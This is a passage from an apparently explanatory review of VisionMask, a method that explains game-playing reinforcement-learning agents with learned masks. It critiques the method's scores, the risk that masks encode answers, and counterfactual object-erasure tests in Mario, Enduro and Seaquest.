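The ranking on deletion, where lower scores are better, also changed between versions. In the preprint, VisionMask beat RISE on Mario (17.1 against 18.9) but lost to SARFA on *Enduro* (34.9 against 33.3) and *Ms. Pac-Man* (19.6 against 18.8), although Zuo and colleagues wrote there that it outperformed all other methods in every environment. The IJCAI version reverses all three results. VisionMask is therefore roughly level with the best older methods on deletion in several environments, and the case for it depends more on accuracy and insertion.

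RISE has the best (lowest) robustness estimate everywhere, with 1.9 on Mario against 38.0 for VisionMask. Its maps are also by far the least sparse, at 2.0 on Mario against 82.3. Its values are nearly equal across the screen, which would make any map look stable. The IJCAI version concludes that such even values contain little information. Someone looking at the map does learn little from them, but RISE's win on Mario deletion means that their order is quite informative. LIME has the sparsest maps on Mario, at 98.3, and one of the worst robustness scores.

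VisionMask's speed advantage is too large to be noise. Zuo and colleagues needed 10 seconds to make masks for the 970 Mario test frames, compared with 52 minutes using RISE and almost 26 hours using LIME. These times exclude training the explainer. The speed makes it practical to test masks on thousands of frames instead of a few chosen ones, though it has no bearing on how faithful the masks are.

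### The score that VisionMask trains on

L_pos, one of VisionMask's own training losses, already rewards something very close to masked accuracy. VisionMask was not trained on the test frames, so it can't have memorised masks for them, but a high score still mainly shows that its training succeeded. LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blur method never optimise this quantity. Explainer is the fairest comparison because it also learns masks that preserve the output. VisionMask's accuracy is higher than Explainer's by 1.1 points on *Ms. Pac-Man*, the smallest gap, and by 8.5 points on *Enduro*, the largest.

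Some of the rival methods' maps were never meant to serve as masks. On Mario, the Greydanus and SARFA maps both have an accuracy of 16.9 per cent, probably because most of their values are low. A value of 0.2 makes a pixel 80 per cent filler, so the agent receives an almost empty screen even if the map ranks the pixels sensibly. Zuo and colleagues suggest that these maps include almost all the pixels, but that wouldn't lower the accuracy, because a mask with values near 1 everywhere would leave the frame nearly unchanged and the agent would act as before. Low values apparently aren't a problem on Highway, where the same two methods reach 92.7 and 97.6 per cent.

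Scoring also needs a filler, and VisionMask trains with the same filler used to score it. In the preprint, black and blurred fillers did not give clear masks, so Zuo and colleagues chose fillers that resemble each game's background. The IJCAI version compares four fillers on Mario. The insertion score is 67.5 with the background colour, 56.9 with a blur, 54.5 with the dataset's average colour and 51.7 with black. On deletion, however, black is best at 16.8 and blur is worst at 25.0. Changing the filler can therefore move a score by almost 16 points, which is more than the gap between VisionMask and its best rival in nearly every cell of the table. A fairer comparison would score every method with several fillers, including some that VisionMask had not trained with.

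### How 95 per cent accuracy can hide failures on rare actions

The agent in *Seaquest* has 18 actions, which include moving, firing, and doing both at once. In the preprint, VisionMask's masked accuracy on this game is 0.95, but its F1 score is 0.47. F1 combines recall and precision. For a given action, recall is the share of frames where the agent chose it on the original state and chooses it again on the masked state. Precision is the share of the agent's choices of that action on masked states that match its choice on the original state. Zuo and colleagues average over actions, so an action that occurs in five frames counts as much as one that occurs in five hundred.

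Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test frames belong to nine common actions, and the masks reproduce the action in every one. The other nine actions share the remaining 50 frames, and the masks fail on all of them. Accuracy is then 95 per cent, but average recall is only 0.50 because nine of the 18 actions have a recall of zero. The actual average recall on *Seaquest* is 0.49, which would fit such a pattern. With so few frames for each rare action, a few failures can also shift the average considerably, so the masks could be somewhat better or worse than this figure suggests.

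The reported F1 does not quite follow from the formula in the preprint, which combines average precision and average recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.581 \times 0.488}{0.581 + 0.488} = 0.53$$

The figure of 0.47 may come from computing F1 for each action and then averaging. The conclusion is the same with either number.

The other games have the same problem to different degrees. Accuracy is 0.91 and F1 is 0.51 on *Enduro*, while on *Ms. Pac-Man* they are 0.98 and 0.77. VisionMask still has the highest F1 on all four games, with a large lead on Mario (0.70 against 0.30 for RISE). Recall also supports the explanation of the low Greydanus and SARFA scores. An agent that chose the same action for every masked frame would have an average recall of one seventh, or 0.14, on Mario. Average recall with Greydanus and SARFA maps is 0.18, so the agent may have been choosing the same action for almost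 all of the nearly empty screens.

The IJCAI version omits precision, recall and F1 from its main comparison. Its accuracy on *Seaquest* rises to 99.6 per cent. That leaves much less room for hidden failures, but they could still include every instance of an action that occurs in one frame out of 500. This matters for counterfactual tests because people often want explanations for unusual actions, such as a sudden retreat.

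### When the position of a mask gives away the answer

A more basic objection applies even to a mask that is accurate on every action. The explainer receives the full frame, so it can predict that the agent will go left. It could then produce a mask that signals "left" to the agent without showing the reason, which is called encoding.

A Mario agent might ignore a scrap of cloud in the top left corner of the full frame, but choose "left" whenever that scrap appears on an otherwise empty screen. An explainer could learn this during training and mark the corner every time Mario goes left because of a Piranha Plant. The mask would be tiny, with 100 per cent masked accuracy and an excellent insertion score, but it would be useless as an explanation because the cloud played no part in the original decision.

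*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a mask can simply encode the image's class when the network that makes the masks (the selector) trains together with the network that reads the masked image (the reader). The proof assumes that each image has exactly one correct class, that there are at least as many pixels as classes, and that the loss penalises larger selections. Under these conditions, the best solution for the pair selects at most one pixel per image. The selector classifies the image itself and signals the class through its choice of pixel, say pixel 12 for a three and pixel 13 for a four. The reader only has to learn this code, and the pixel's value doesn't matter.

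This also happened in practice with L2X, an existing method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel out of 784, and the model that received only that pixel still identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time, although no single pixel of a handwritten digit contains that much information.

To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which they hid each pixel with a probability of one half. Because the pixels were hidden at random, their pattern carried no information about the digit, and the classifier had to learn from the values of the visible pixels. When EVAL-X was given only the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with ten digits. They then developed REAL-X, which trains a selector with a classifier of this kind. Its accuracy was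 93.8 per cent with its own classifier and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X.

The results on chest X-rays were similar. The task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about half of the images in each group. Three methods with jointly trained readers were at least 73 per cent accurate when scored by their own readers, but only 52 to 54 per cent accurate under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether each selection contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

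A selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues built artificial data in which one variable determined which of two sets of variables produced the answer. REAL-X selected the deciding variable every time, while L2X did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. In Mario, the deciding feature might be the star that makes him briefly invincible. An agent might normally avoid a walking enemy but run through it when Mario has the star. If the explainer uses the star to choose its mask but marks only the open ground ahead, the agent may still run right on the masked frame, even though the mask omits the star that made the enemy irrelevant.

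Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the idea generally in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing that the explainer selected certain inputs helps to predict the answer even when the values of those inputs are already known. Suppose the scrap of cloud appears in 1,000 frames and Mario goes left in 150 of them. Someone who sees only the cloud should give left a probability of 15 per cent. If the explainer marks the cloud in exactly those 150 frames, someone who also knows that it was marked can be certain of left. The extra 85 percentage points come from the selection, not the pixels. An explanation that doesn't encode contains all the informative inputs used to produce it.

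Puli and colleagues also prove that several existing scores, including EVAL-X, do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. EVAL-X caught the obvious one-pixel code, but an explanation can score well on it and still contain encoding. ROAR, another of these scores, is computed by training a new model on the masked inputs, and Jethani and colleagues had already pointed out that this model can learn the code. The *Enduro* agents that Shi and colleagues trained on SSINet's masked frames could have done the same. Part of their high score could come from the positions of the masks, which a network with access to the full frame had chosen. Puli and colleagues propose a replacement called STRIPE-X, which they prove ranks the two kinds of explanation correctly. They use it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

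### Does VisionMask's training prevent this?

Unlike the model in L2X, VisionMask's agent is frozen and can't learn a code, so the explainer can only use signals that the agent already responds to. Jethani and colleagues criticize methods that query the original model for a different reason, because masked images are unlike anything the model trained on. But the two problems can combine. The agent wasn't trained on images like a scrap of cloud on an empty screen, so it may respond to them in arbitrary ways. The explainer can find these responses because its gradients run through the agent.

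The entropy loss discourages the corner patch. It penalises a mask that covers only the cloud and leaves out the Piranha Plant, just as it favours marking both of two plants. But it does not push the explainer to remove the cloud once the mask includes the plant. A viewer might then see both regions highlighted, even though the plant is a genuine reason for the agent's action and the cloud is only a signal.

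The area limit helps only partly. It keeps the explainer from covering the screen with an elaborate pattern and discourages unnecessary regions, but a code can be very small. In the proof by Jethani and colleagues, the penalty on size drives the selection down to a single pixel. If a cloud of 50 pixels produces "left" as reliably as a plant of 200 pixels, the area limit favours the cloud, and only the entropy loss works against it.

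Erasing the marked region from the intact frame is a better check, because the agent receives a mostly normal screen. If the mask showed only the cloud, erasing the cloud would leave the plant in view and Mario would still go left. Deletion scores come closest to this check in their early steps, when most of the frame is still there, and the preprint reports them separately for the first quarter of the pixels. In those steps, the agent's average probability for its original action was 0.20 on Mario with VisionMask's ranking, against 0.28 with RISE's, the next best. On *Ms. Pac-Man* it was 0.23 against 0.35 for SARFA, and on *Seaquest* 0.07 against 0.11. VisionMask did worse than SARFA on *Enduro*, with 0.37 against 0.35. These figures are decent evidence that the highly ranked pixels usually include something the agent needs in the full frame, and a mask that showed only arbitrary signals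 could not achieve them.

The check is only partly independent, because the entropy loss trains the explainer on leftover states made with the same filler. It also can't show that each marked region matters. If erasing the plant and the cloud together changes the action, the plant alone may have caused the change. Testing this would require erasing them separately, preferably with a filler that wasn't used to train the explainer.

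### What if the agent knew nothing?

Another way to test an explanation method is to replace the agent's trained weights with random numbers, make new maps for the same frames and compare them with the old ones. An agent with random weights has learned nothing about Piranha Plants. If its maps still highlight them as before, the method is probably responding to conspicuous objects in the image and not to anything the agent learned. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that found that explanations of models with random weights, or with random targets, could still look acceptable. A map that makes sense to a human viewer is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

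A learned mask needs a slightly different version of this test. Once trained, VisionMask's explainer no longer uses the agent's network, so it would produce the same mask for the same frame and action even if the agent's weights changed. Researchers would have to train a new explainer against the randomised agent and compare its masks with the originals. Some similarity would be unsurprising, because even a random network can respond more strongly to sharp edges than to plain sky, but nearly identical masks would be a serious problem.

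Passing the test would still not rule out encoding. The agent's response to a scrap of cloud depends on its weights, so new weights would require a different signal, and the masks would change just as a faithful method's masks should.

One test would be to take the trained Mario agent, assign each frame one of the seven actions at random, and train an explainer to find a small mask that makes the agent choose that action. For most frames, the assigned action would be one the agent did not take. If the explainer succeeded in, say, 90 per cent of new frames, small masks could make the agent choose almost any action, and VisionMask's accuracy of 95.9 per cent on Mario would be weak evidence about the agent's reasons. If it mostly failed, that accuracy would be much stronger evidence. The main comparisons in both versions of VisionMask use only trained agents and the actions they chose, so they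 don't settle the question.

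## How is a mask turned into a counterfactual test, and what have such tests found?

A mask gives a number to every pixel, but people usually ask about objects, such as a plant or a car. Testing an object means deciding which pixels belong to it, erasing them, filling the hole and running the agent again. Zuo and colleagues describe most of these steps in an appendix to the August 2025 version of their VisionMask paper and apply them to eleven frames from three games.

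### From a mask to an edited frame

The procedure uses only the mask for the action the agent chose. Zuo and colleagues set every value below the mask's average to zero, then run the frame through Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines whatever looks like a separate object. They chose it over ordinary object detectors because those are trained on photographs and do badly on game graphics. Most detectors also mark objects with rectangles, which would include much of the sky around a Piranha Plant.

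Segment Anything proposes outlines around a grid of points, 64 along each side of the image. It keeps an outline if it estimates the outline's quality to be at least 0.7 and if a stability score, which measures how little the outline changes under a stricter or looser cut-off, is at least 0.8. A person sets all three numbers, and they affect whether a pipe counts as one object or several.

Each remaining outline then receives a share of the mask. Zuo and colleagues describe this calculation in words, which most likely amount to

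$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\sum_x m[x]\, o_j[x]}{\sum_x m[x]}$$

where m is the mask after the small values have gone, and o_j is 1 inside outline j and 0 outside it. Outlines with a share below 0.05, another number that a person chose, drop out. Someone then labels the rest by hand as "Goomba", "right pipe" and so on.

Setting the small values to zero can greatly change the shares. Suppose that a Mario frame has 61,440 pixels, that the plant covers 400 of them with a mask value of 0.9, and that every other pixel has a value of 0.02. If the sky covers 40,000 pixels, it has 51 per cent of the mask's total value and the plant has 23 per cent. The average value is 0.026, so setting everything below the average to zero leaves only the plant, whose share rises to 100 per cent. Zuo and colleagues do this so that the sky doesn't score highly merely because it is big. This is reasonable, but it means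 that an object with a 30 per cent share doesn't necessarily account for 30 per cent of the decision.

The shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent either. In one Mario frame, the shares of two bricks, a bush and Mario total 104.84 per cent. Overlapping outlines could cause this, but so could a copying error, since three of the four figures are identical at 25.23 per cent.

The appendix describes the erasing in less detail. It uses the outlines to calculate shares, but does not specify whether they also set the boundary of the erased region. Some of the edits clearly required a person to decide what to erase. In one frame only the top section of a pipe disappears, in another half of an oxygen gauge, and in a third "most of" a race track.

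A person also picks the filler for each game. In *Enduro*, as in Mario, the filler is the background colour of the frame being edited. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, it is a stored picture of empty sea and the background of the oxygen gauge, so an erased shark becomes water and an erased piece of the gauge becomes gauge background. The last step is to run the agent on the edited state and check for a flip.

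### Do all four frames change?

VisionMask produces a single two-dimensional mask for each action, rather than a separate one for each of the four frames in the Mario agent's input. Zuo and colleagues don't specify whether they erase an object from all four frames or only from the latest.

If an experimenter erases a plant from only the latest of the agent's four input frames, the agent receives a plant that vanishes between frames rather than a level without a plant. Erasing the same region from all four frames can leave traces of a moving object. An enemy that moves two pixels per frame is six pixels away in the oldest frame, so an outline drawn around its latest position would leave a strip of it there. The stored Mario frames measure 256 by 240 pixels and the agent's input 84 by 84, which would shrink the strip to about two pixels. That is probably harmless for a slow enemy, but might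 not be for a car that grows quickly as it approaches.

Either way, the agent could be responding to strange motion instead of the object's absence. Anyone who repeats these tests should locate the object in each frame of the stack and erase it there.

### Mario: plants, pipes and a brick wall

The table covers the edits in the appendix for which Zuo and colleagues name both actions in their text. "Faster" means the accelerating version of an action.

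| Game | Erased region | Share of mask | Action before | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Piranha Plant | not given | left | jump right |
| Mario | Goomba (a walking enemy) | 31.62%, listed with a bush | jump right, faster | jump |
| Mario | top of the second pipe | 29.2% for the pipe | jump right, faster | jump |
| Mario | brick wall | 28.78% | jump right | jump right, faster |
| Mario | ground behind Mario | not given | jump right | jump right |
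| Enduro | approaching blue car | 8.33% | left | left, faster |
| Enduro | blue car on the right | 11.25% | accelerate | right, faster |
| Enduro | car in a collision | 16.10% | left | left, faster |
| Enduro | most of the track | 27.58% | right, faster | left, faster |
| Seaquest | shark | 5.65% | down and fire | down and right |
| Seaquest | half the oxygen gauge | 53.51% | down, left and fire | left |

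Zuo and colleagues say the action changed from "left" to "jump right" because the plant no longer threatened Mario, but they observed only the change itself. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, they specify that they removed the plant at the top of the first pipe, while in the 2024 preprint they attribute the move left to "Piranha Plants", in the plural. If a second plant was still on the screen, it was evidently not enough to keep Mario moving left.

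The results for the Goomba and the pipe are harder to explain. Removing either one changes the agent's action from an accelerated rightward jump to a plain jump, and Zuo and colleagues tentatively suggest that both regions caused the original action. That fits the original action, since Mario has an enemy and a pipe to clear, but it doesn't explain why the agent would stop moving right when removing an obstacle makes the way ahead easier.

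Their explanation of the brick wall is better because it covers both actions. Mario can clear the wall with an ordinary jump to the right. Once the wall is gone, the next obstacle is a gap in the ground, which he needs to accelerate to cross safely. They could have tested this explanation by pasting ground over the gap as well. If the gap is why Mario accelerates, he should then no longer do so.

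In the same frame, they erased the ground behind Mario and the action stayed the same, which they take as support for their explanation. This is the only one of these edits that works as a control, meaning an edit that should make no difference if the explanation is right. It's a fairly easy control, since Mario has already passed that ground. Erasing a bush in front of him, about as large as the wall, would have been a harder one. They introduce all the edits as removals of the most important regions, but they don't give the ground's share of the mask. If the mask did mark the ground as important, the unchanged action is evidence against the mask.

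In another frame, Mario is between two brick obstacles. Zuo and colleagues write that jumping is necessary in the original frame and unnecessary once the bricks are gone, and conclude that the bricks may have caused the jump. But whether a jump is necessary depends on the level, and a person can see that without running the agent. In describing this example, they don't name the action the agent chose after the edit.

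The appendix also contains six illustrated examples, two from each game, most of which pair the edit with a sentence labelled "human explanation". A person wrote this sentence after looking at the frame, and it is the standard used when a caption says that VisionMask "correctly" identified an object. In one example, removing two Koopas, which are turtle-like enemies, changes "jump right" to "right". The preprint explains a similar jump as an attempt to land on the Koopas and collect the reward. But an agent that was jumping only to get past them unharmed would also stop jumping, so the edit can't distinguish between these explanations. In the other Mario example, removing a platform changes "jump right" to "jump", which fits the explanation that Mario was going to land on it.

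### Enduro: which part of the action changed?

The *Enduro* agent's actions combine steering with speed. Several of the edits change only the steering or only the speed, but the explanations often concern the one that didn't change.

Zuo and colleagues write that, in the frame with the approaching blue car, the agent moves left to avoid a collision. When they erase the car, the agent still moves left, but it also accelerates. The test therefore supports the claim that the car kept the agent from accelerating, but not the claim that the car made it steer left. Zuo and colleagues add that accelerating to the left could have led to a crash in the original frame, which is a reason for the lower speed.

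The collision frame has the same problem. The agent has already hit a car while moving left, and Zuo and colleagues call this car the main cause of the move. But after the edit, the agent still moves left, only faster.

The result is the opposite for the blue car on the right. The agent accelerates both before and after the edit, but steers right only after it. Zuo and colleagues attribute the acceleration to the car, arguing that going right would have caused a crash. That explains why the agent didn't steer right, but not why it accelerated.

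The network picks one of nine combined actions rather than choosing steering and speed separately, so "left" and "left, faster" are two different outputs. An explanation of why it chose one over the other should therefore be about the pair, such as "left at this speed and not left with acceleration". But for the explanation to be that the agent went left because of the car, the direction has to change.

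Another illustrated case is a better example of avoidance. The agent steers right while accelerating, with cars on its left. After Zuo and colleagues remove those cars, it steers left while still accelerating, as we'd expect if the cars were keeping it away from the left side.

The caption of the other illustrated *Enduro* example describes the original action in two contradictory ways. It first describes the agent as moving right at its current speed because a car in front blocks the way. It then reports that removing the front cars lets the agent accelerate instead of choosing "Right + accelerate". The contradiction matters because the two action labels are the entire result. If the original action already included acceleration, the edit removed the steering and the explanation about speed is wrong.

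The most dramatic *Enduro* result comes from erasing most of the track, which changes the agent's action from "right, faster" to "left, faster". Zuo and colleagues consider it obvious that the right-hand bend was the main cause of the right turn. It is plausible that the agent follows the road, but that wouldn't explain why it turns left once most of the road is gone. The agent may happen to steer left when the screen shows hardly any road, a situation it is unlikely to have met in training. A more direct test would redraw the track so that it runs straight or bends left, and check whether the agent steers accordingly.

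### Seaquest: a shark and an oxygen gauge

In *Seaquest*, the submarine shoots sharks, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. The shark in the first frame has the smallest share in the table, at 5.65 per cent, yet erasing it stops the agent from firing. With a cut-off of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the shark would not have been listed as an object. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether removing an object will change the action, partly because small objects have few pixels.

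In the preprint, Zuo and colleagues call the shark the cause of the "downward and fire action". According to the appendix, however, when the shark is removed, the agent stops firing but still moves down, now also to the right, so the test supports their explanation only for the firing. They report a similar result for a second frame, where removing a shark replaces firing with a movement. In one illustrated example, removing a diver makes the submarine stop moving up, which fits their explanation that it was on its way to a rescue.

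The edit to the oxygen gauge changes an amount instead of removing an object. The submarine is at the surface with a full tank, and the agent chooses to dive, move left and fire. After Zuo and colleagues erase half of the gauge, the agent only moves left and stays at the surface. They conclude that the oxygen level was the main cause of the dive. A sensible human player with half a tank might well wait too, so this looks like good evidence that the agent uses the gauge as a measure of oxygen.

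One of the illustrated examples makes this less certain. The submarine waits at the surface, and the human explanation is that it is waiting for its oxygen to recharge fully. When Zuo and colleagues remove the rightmost part of the gauge, the submarine starts operating. If the edit makes the tank look emptier, the agent should have even more reason to wait. Erasing part of the gauge in the other frame has the opposite effect, keeping the submarine at the surface.

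The two results might be compatible. If the erased part in the second example was the unfilled end of the gauge, the agent may have treated the rest as a full tank. Or the agent may react to some visual detail of the gauge that doesn't track the amount of oxygen. Zuo and colleagues don't discuss the two examples together. Shortening the gauge in both frames by a tenth at a time would show whether there is a level below which the agent reliably stays up.

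### How often does erasing a marked object change the action?

Zuo and colleagues give examples but don't report the share of test frames in which erasing the highest-scoring object changes the agent's action. The test sets contain about 970 frames for Mario and 1,000 each for *Enduro* and *Seaquest*. All the published examples come from these three games, although the paper also has masks for *Ms. Pac-Man*, the shooting game VizDoom and the highway simulator.

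The appendix describes each of its eleven frames as a random state, and all eleven appear to include at least one edit that changed the action. The sample may not be random, because one frame is the Piranha Plant example from the body of the paper, which someone presumably picked as a good illustration. We also don't know how many objects were erased in each frame before an edit changed the action. A flip rate of 76 per cent would produce eleven flips out of eleven random frames only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate would probably be higher if the sample were random. If the frames were chosen because they contained a flip, they show that such flips exist but not how common they are.

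A proper count would fix the rule in advance. For each of N test frames, the program erases the object with the largest share and records whether the action flips. It then restores the frame, erases a control region of about the same size to which the mask gives low values, and records the result again. The useful number is the difference:

$$\text{Excess flips} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\text{flip}_n^{\text{marked}} - \text{flip}_n^{\text{control}}\big)$$

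Each flip counts as 1 and each unchanged action as 0. Suppose that altering the marked objects produces 600 flips in 1,000 frames. If altering the control regions produces 100, the excess is 0.50, and the masks clearly pick out objects that matter more to the agent's action than the control regions do. If the controls produce 550, the excess is only 0.05, and the agent is mostly reacting to any change in the frame. The published examples are compatible with both outcomes, because one unchanged action, after the ground was removed, isn't enough to estimate the control rate.

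This count would take little time. VisionMask is fast, and hand labelling, the slowest part of the procedure, would be unnecessary because the program can erase an outline without identifying it as a Goomba.

Reporting the action probabilities before and after each edit would also help, but Zuo and colleagues don't do this for any of their examples. An edit that lowers "left" from 0.46 to 0.38 and raises "jump right" from 0.31 to 0.39 counts as a flip, while one that lowers "left" from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't, even though it affects the agent much more.

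## What does a changed action show?

In most of their examples, Zuo and colleagues conclude that an object caused the agent's action because erasing the object changes the action. This reasoning follows the but-for test, which says that A caused E if E would not have happened without A. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) illustrates the test with Alice, who got a tan in Rome and would not have got one if she had not gone there.

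We can run a frozen agent on an image with a Piranha Plant and on a copy that differs only where the plant was. If the most probable action changes, the edit caused the change. This doesn't establish that Mario went left because of the plant, since the agent may have been so undecided that almost any edit would have changed its action. The test can also miss an object that matters, because removing it may not change the action if another object has the same effect.

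### Near ties

Action flips are a poor measure of how far an edit moves the agent's probabilities, as the earlier figures for "left" showed. These two invented frames, in which Mario has only three actions, show the size of the change in probabilities.

| Image | Left | Jump right | Stay | Flip | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A, original | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | | |
| Frame A, bush erased | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | yes | 0.03 |
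| Frame B, original | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | | |
| Frame B, plant erased | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | no | 0.40 |

The last column is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s') \rvert$$

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to compare an agent before and after a training update. In agents that learn action values for Atari games, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. In *Pong*, the figure was still about 5 per cent after the agent had stopped improving. A training method that widens the gap between the best action value and the others substantially reduced these changes, which suggests that near ties partly explain them.

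This evidence is indirect because the updates changed the network's weights, not the image. But if one more update can change the preferred action in 5 or 10 per cent of states, small edits to the image can probably change it too, regardless of what they erase.

Reporting the action probabilities beside each changed action would reveal near ties. For agents that learn action values, the gap between the two highest values is more informative, because softmax probabilities computed from those values depend on the scale of the rewards. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure how much an image classifier relies on a visual cue by how far the logit of the predicted class falls when they remove the cue. They note that a cue can matter a lot without changing the predicted class. For an agent, however, a fall in the chosen action's logit can mislead, because all the logits might have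 fallen by the same amount, which does not affect the action probabilities.

For robot policies whose movements vary continuously, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, define a region's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions with and without that region. In practice, they blur random sets of regions and average the squared difference between the predicted movements. This avoids having to decide how large a difference in movement counts as a different action.

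### Flips that come from sampling

If the agent samples its actions, two draws from the original frame A would differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2 = 1 - (0.36^2 + 0.34^2 + 0.30^2) = 0.665$$

An experimenter who sampled one action before an edit and another after it would therefore see the action change about 66 per cent of the time even if the edit did nothing. Comparing the most probable actions avoids this, but only if the experimenter uses the most probable action for the original image too. Zuo and colleagues write their recorded actions as samples from the policy, but in their accuracy formula the policy gives a single action. If the recorded actions are samples, the one for frame A would differ from the most probable action 64 per cent of the time even with nothing erased.

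If the agent samples its actions when it plays, we may want to test it that way. The original and edited images should then share a random draw, a technique called common random numbers. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses it to compare conditions in experiments with trained agents that exchange messages. For frame A, let u be a random number between 0 and 1. On the original image, the agent goes left if u is below 0.36, jumps right if it is between 0.36 and 0.70, and otherwise stays. With the bush erased, the boundaries move to 0.33 and 0.67. The same u gives different actions only between 0.33 and 0.36 or between 0.67 and 0.70, which is 6 per cent of the time. With separate draws, the actions would differ 67 per cent of the time, and almost as often if the image were not edited.

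Randomness is harder to control when the experimenter restores a saved game and lets the agent play on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this by running a fixed program in place of an agent from 24 saved states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. When they started all the copies with the same random seed, the copies of each state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, so comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. The copies differed from the original because the saved states didn't include the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, every copy matched the original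 run.

### Two enemies, either of which is enough

Suppose Mario jumps if a Goomba is ahead and otherwise runs right. This invented frame has two Goombas, one near and one far. The numbers are the probabilities of a jump.

| | Far Goomba present | Far Goomba erased |
|---|---|---|
| **Near Goomba present** | jump (0.90) | jump (0.85) |
| **Near Goomba erased** | jump (0.85) | run right (0.10) |

Erasing one Goomba at a time misses their combined effect, as with the two Piranha Plants. Erasing either Goomba alone lowers the probability of a jump by only 5 percentage points, while erasing both lowers it by 80. Reporting probabilities would therefore hardly help single-removal tests detect the effect.

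An object is necessary for an action if erasing only that object changes the action. It is sufficient if the action stays the same when we erase the other objects. Each Goomba here is sufficient for the jump, but neither is necessary. If Mario jumped only when both were present, each would be necessary and neither sufficient. Erasing either one would then change the action, and a reader might wrongly conclude that either Goomba alone would make Mario jump.

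*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) has an example that combines the two patterns. A model outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features are 1, for a total of 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is necessary. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 leaves exactly 0.5, so neither is necessary. Setting both to 0 leaves 0.4 and changes the output, so x₁ isn't sufficient by itself.

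VisionMask's masked accuracy tests whether the marked regions are sufficient for the agent to choose the same action, since the agent receives nothing else. Erasing a marked object tests whether that object is necessary. Even faithful masks could therefore combine 95.9 per cent accuracy on Mario with a low flip rate. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) similarly reports that, in some photographs, a small patch was enough for the classifier to recognise the object, but removing that patch did not lower its confidence.

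In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured necessity and sufficiency for language models that recommended financial advisors or rated the risk of prompts. Each model named the three factors that had influenced it most. To score a factor's necessity, the researchers changed it and counted how often the output changed in three trials. To score its sufficiency, they kept it, removed the other changeable information and counted how often the output stayed the same. Across models, the correlation between the two rankings of the named factors ranged from only 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the prompts. A high score for one property therefore does not reliably indicate a high score for the other.

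Both definitions also depend on what replaces the erased part. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) formally defines an event as necessary if at least one alternative to it would change the outcome. That definition is too lenient for pixels, because someone who tries enough replacements will probably find one that changes the action. The experimenter should choose the replacement before running the test.

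Sufficiency similarly depends on the surroundings. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes being sufficient in every context from being sufficient in the actual one. A Goomba that makes Mario jump on an otherwise empty screen may not make him jump when a pipe is behind it. If ten other objects can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible surroundings, and a masked frame tests one of them.

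### How common is redundancy?

The best measurement comes from image classifiers. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. In their widest search, 18 per cent of the images had two to four such sets with no patch in common, and in their narrowest, 11 per cent had two or three. A wider search might find more. The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper also reports an average of 1.87 separate sets per image, which is too high to fit these percentages.

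A game agent may have more redundancy than this, because a screen often contains several enemies of the same type, or less, because the agent's choice between two similar actions may depend on a single detail.

Testing every combination of ten objects would take 1,024 images, but testing them singly and in pairs takes 55. Erasing everything the mask marks and then restoring one object at a time takes even fewer images. If Mario stops jumping when everything marked is erased and jumps again when either Goomba is restored, each Goomba is sufficient for the jump in those surroundings. This test would miss a second Goomba that the mask hadn't marked, because it would still be on the screen and Mario would still jump.

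The Shapley value gives each object a single score by averaging the object's effect over every order of removal. Erasing the near Goomba lowers the probability of a jump by 0.05 if it is erased first and by 0.75 if it is erased after the far one, so its score is 0.40. The far Goomba gets the same score. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison for teams of language models. When each team member has a duplicate, removing one member at a time assigns almost no credit to anyone, whereas a reasonable method should give duplicates equal credit. However, a score of 0.40 for each Goomba would also fit a case where their effects add up, so these scores shouldn't replace the table of combinations.

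### Is each Goomba a cause?

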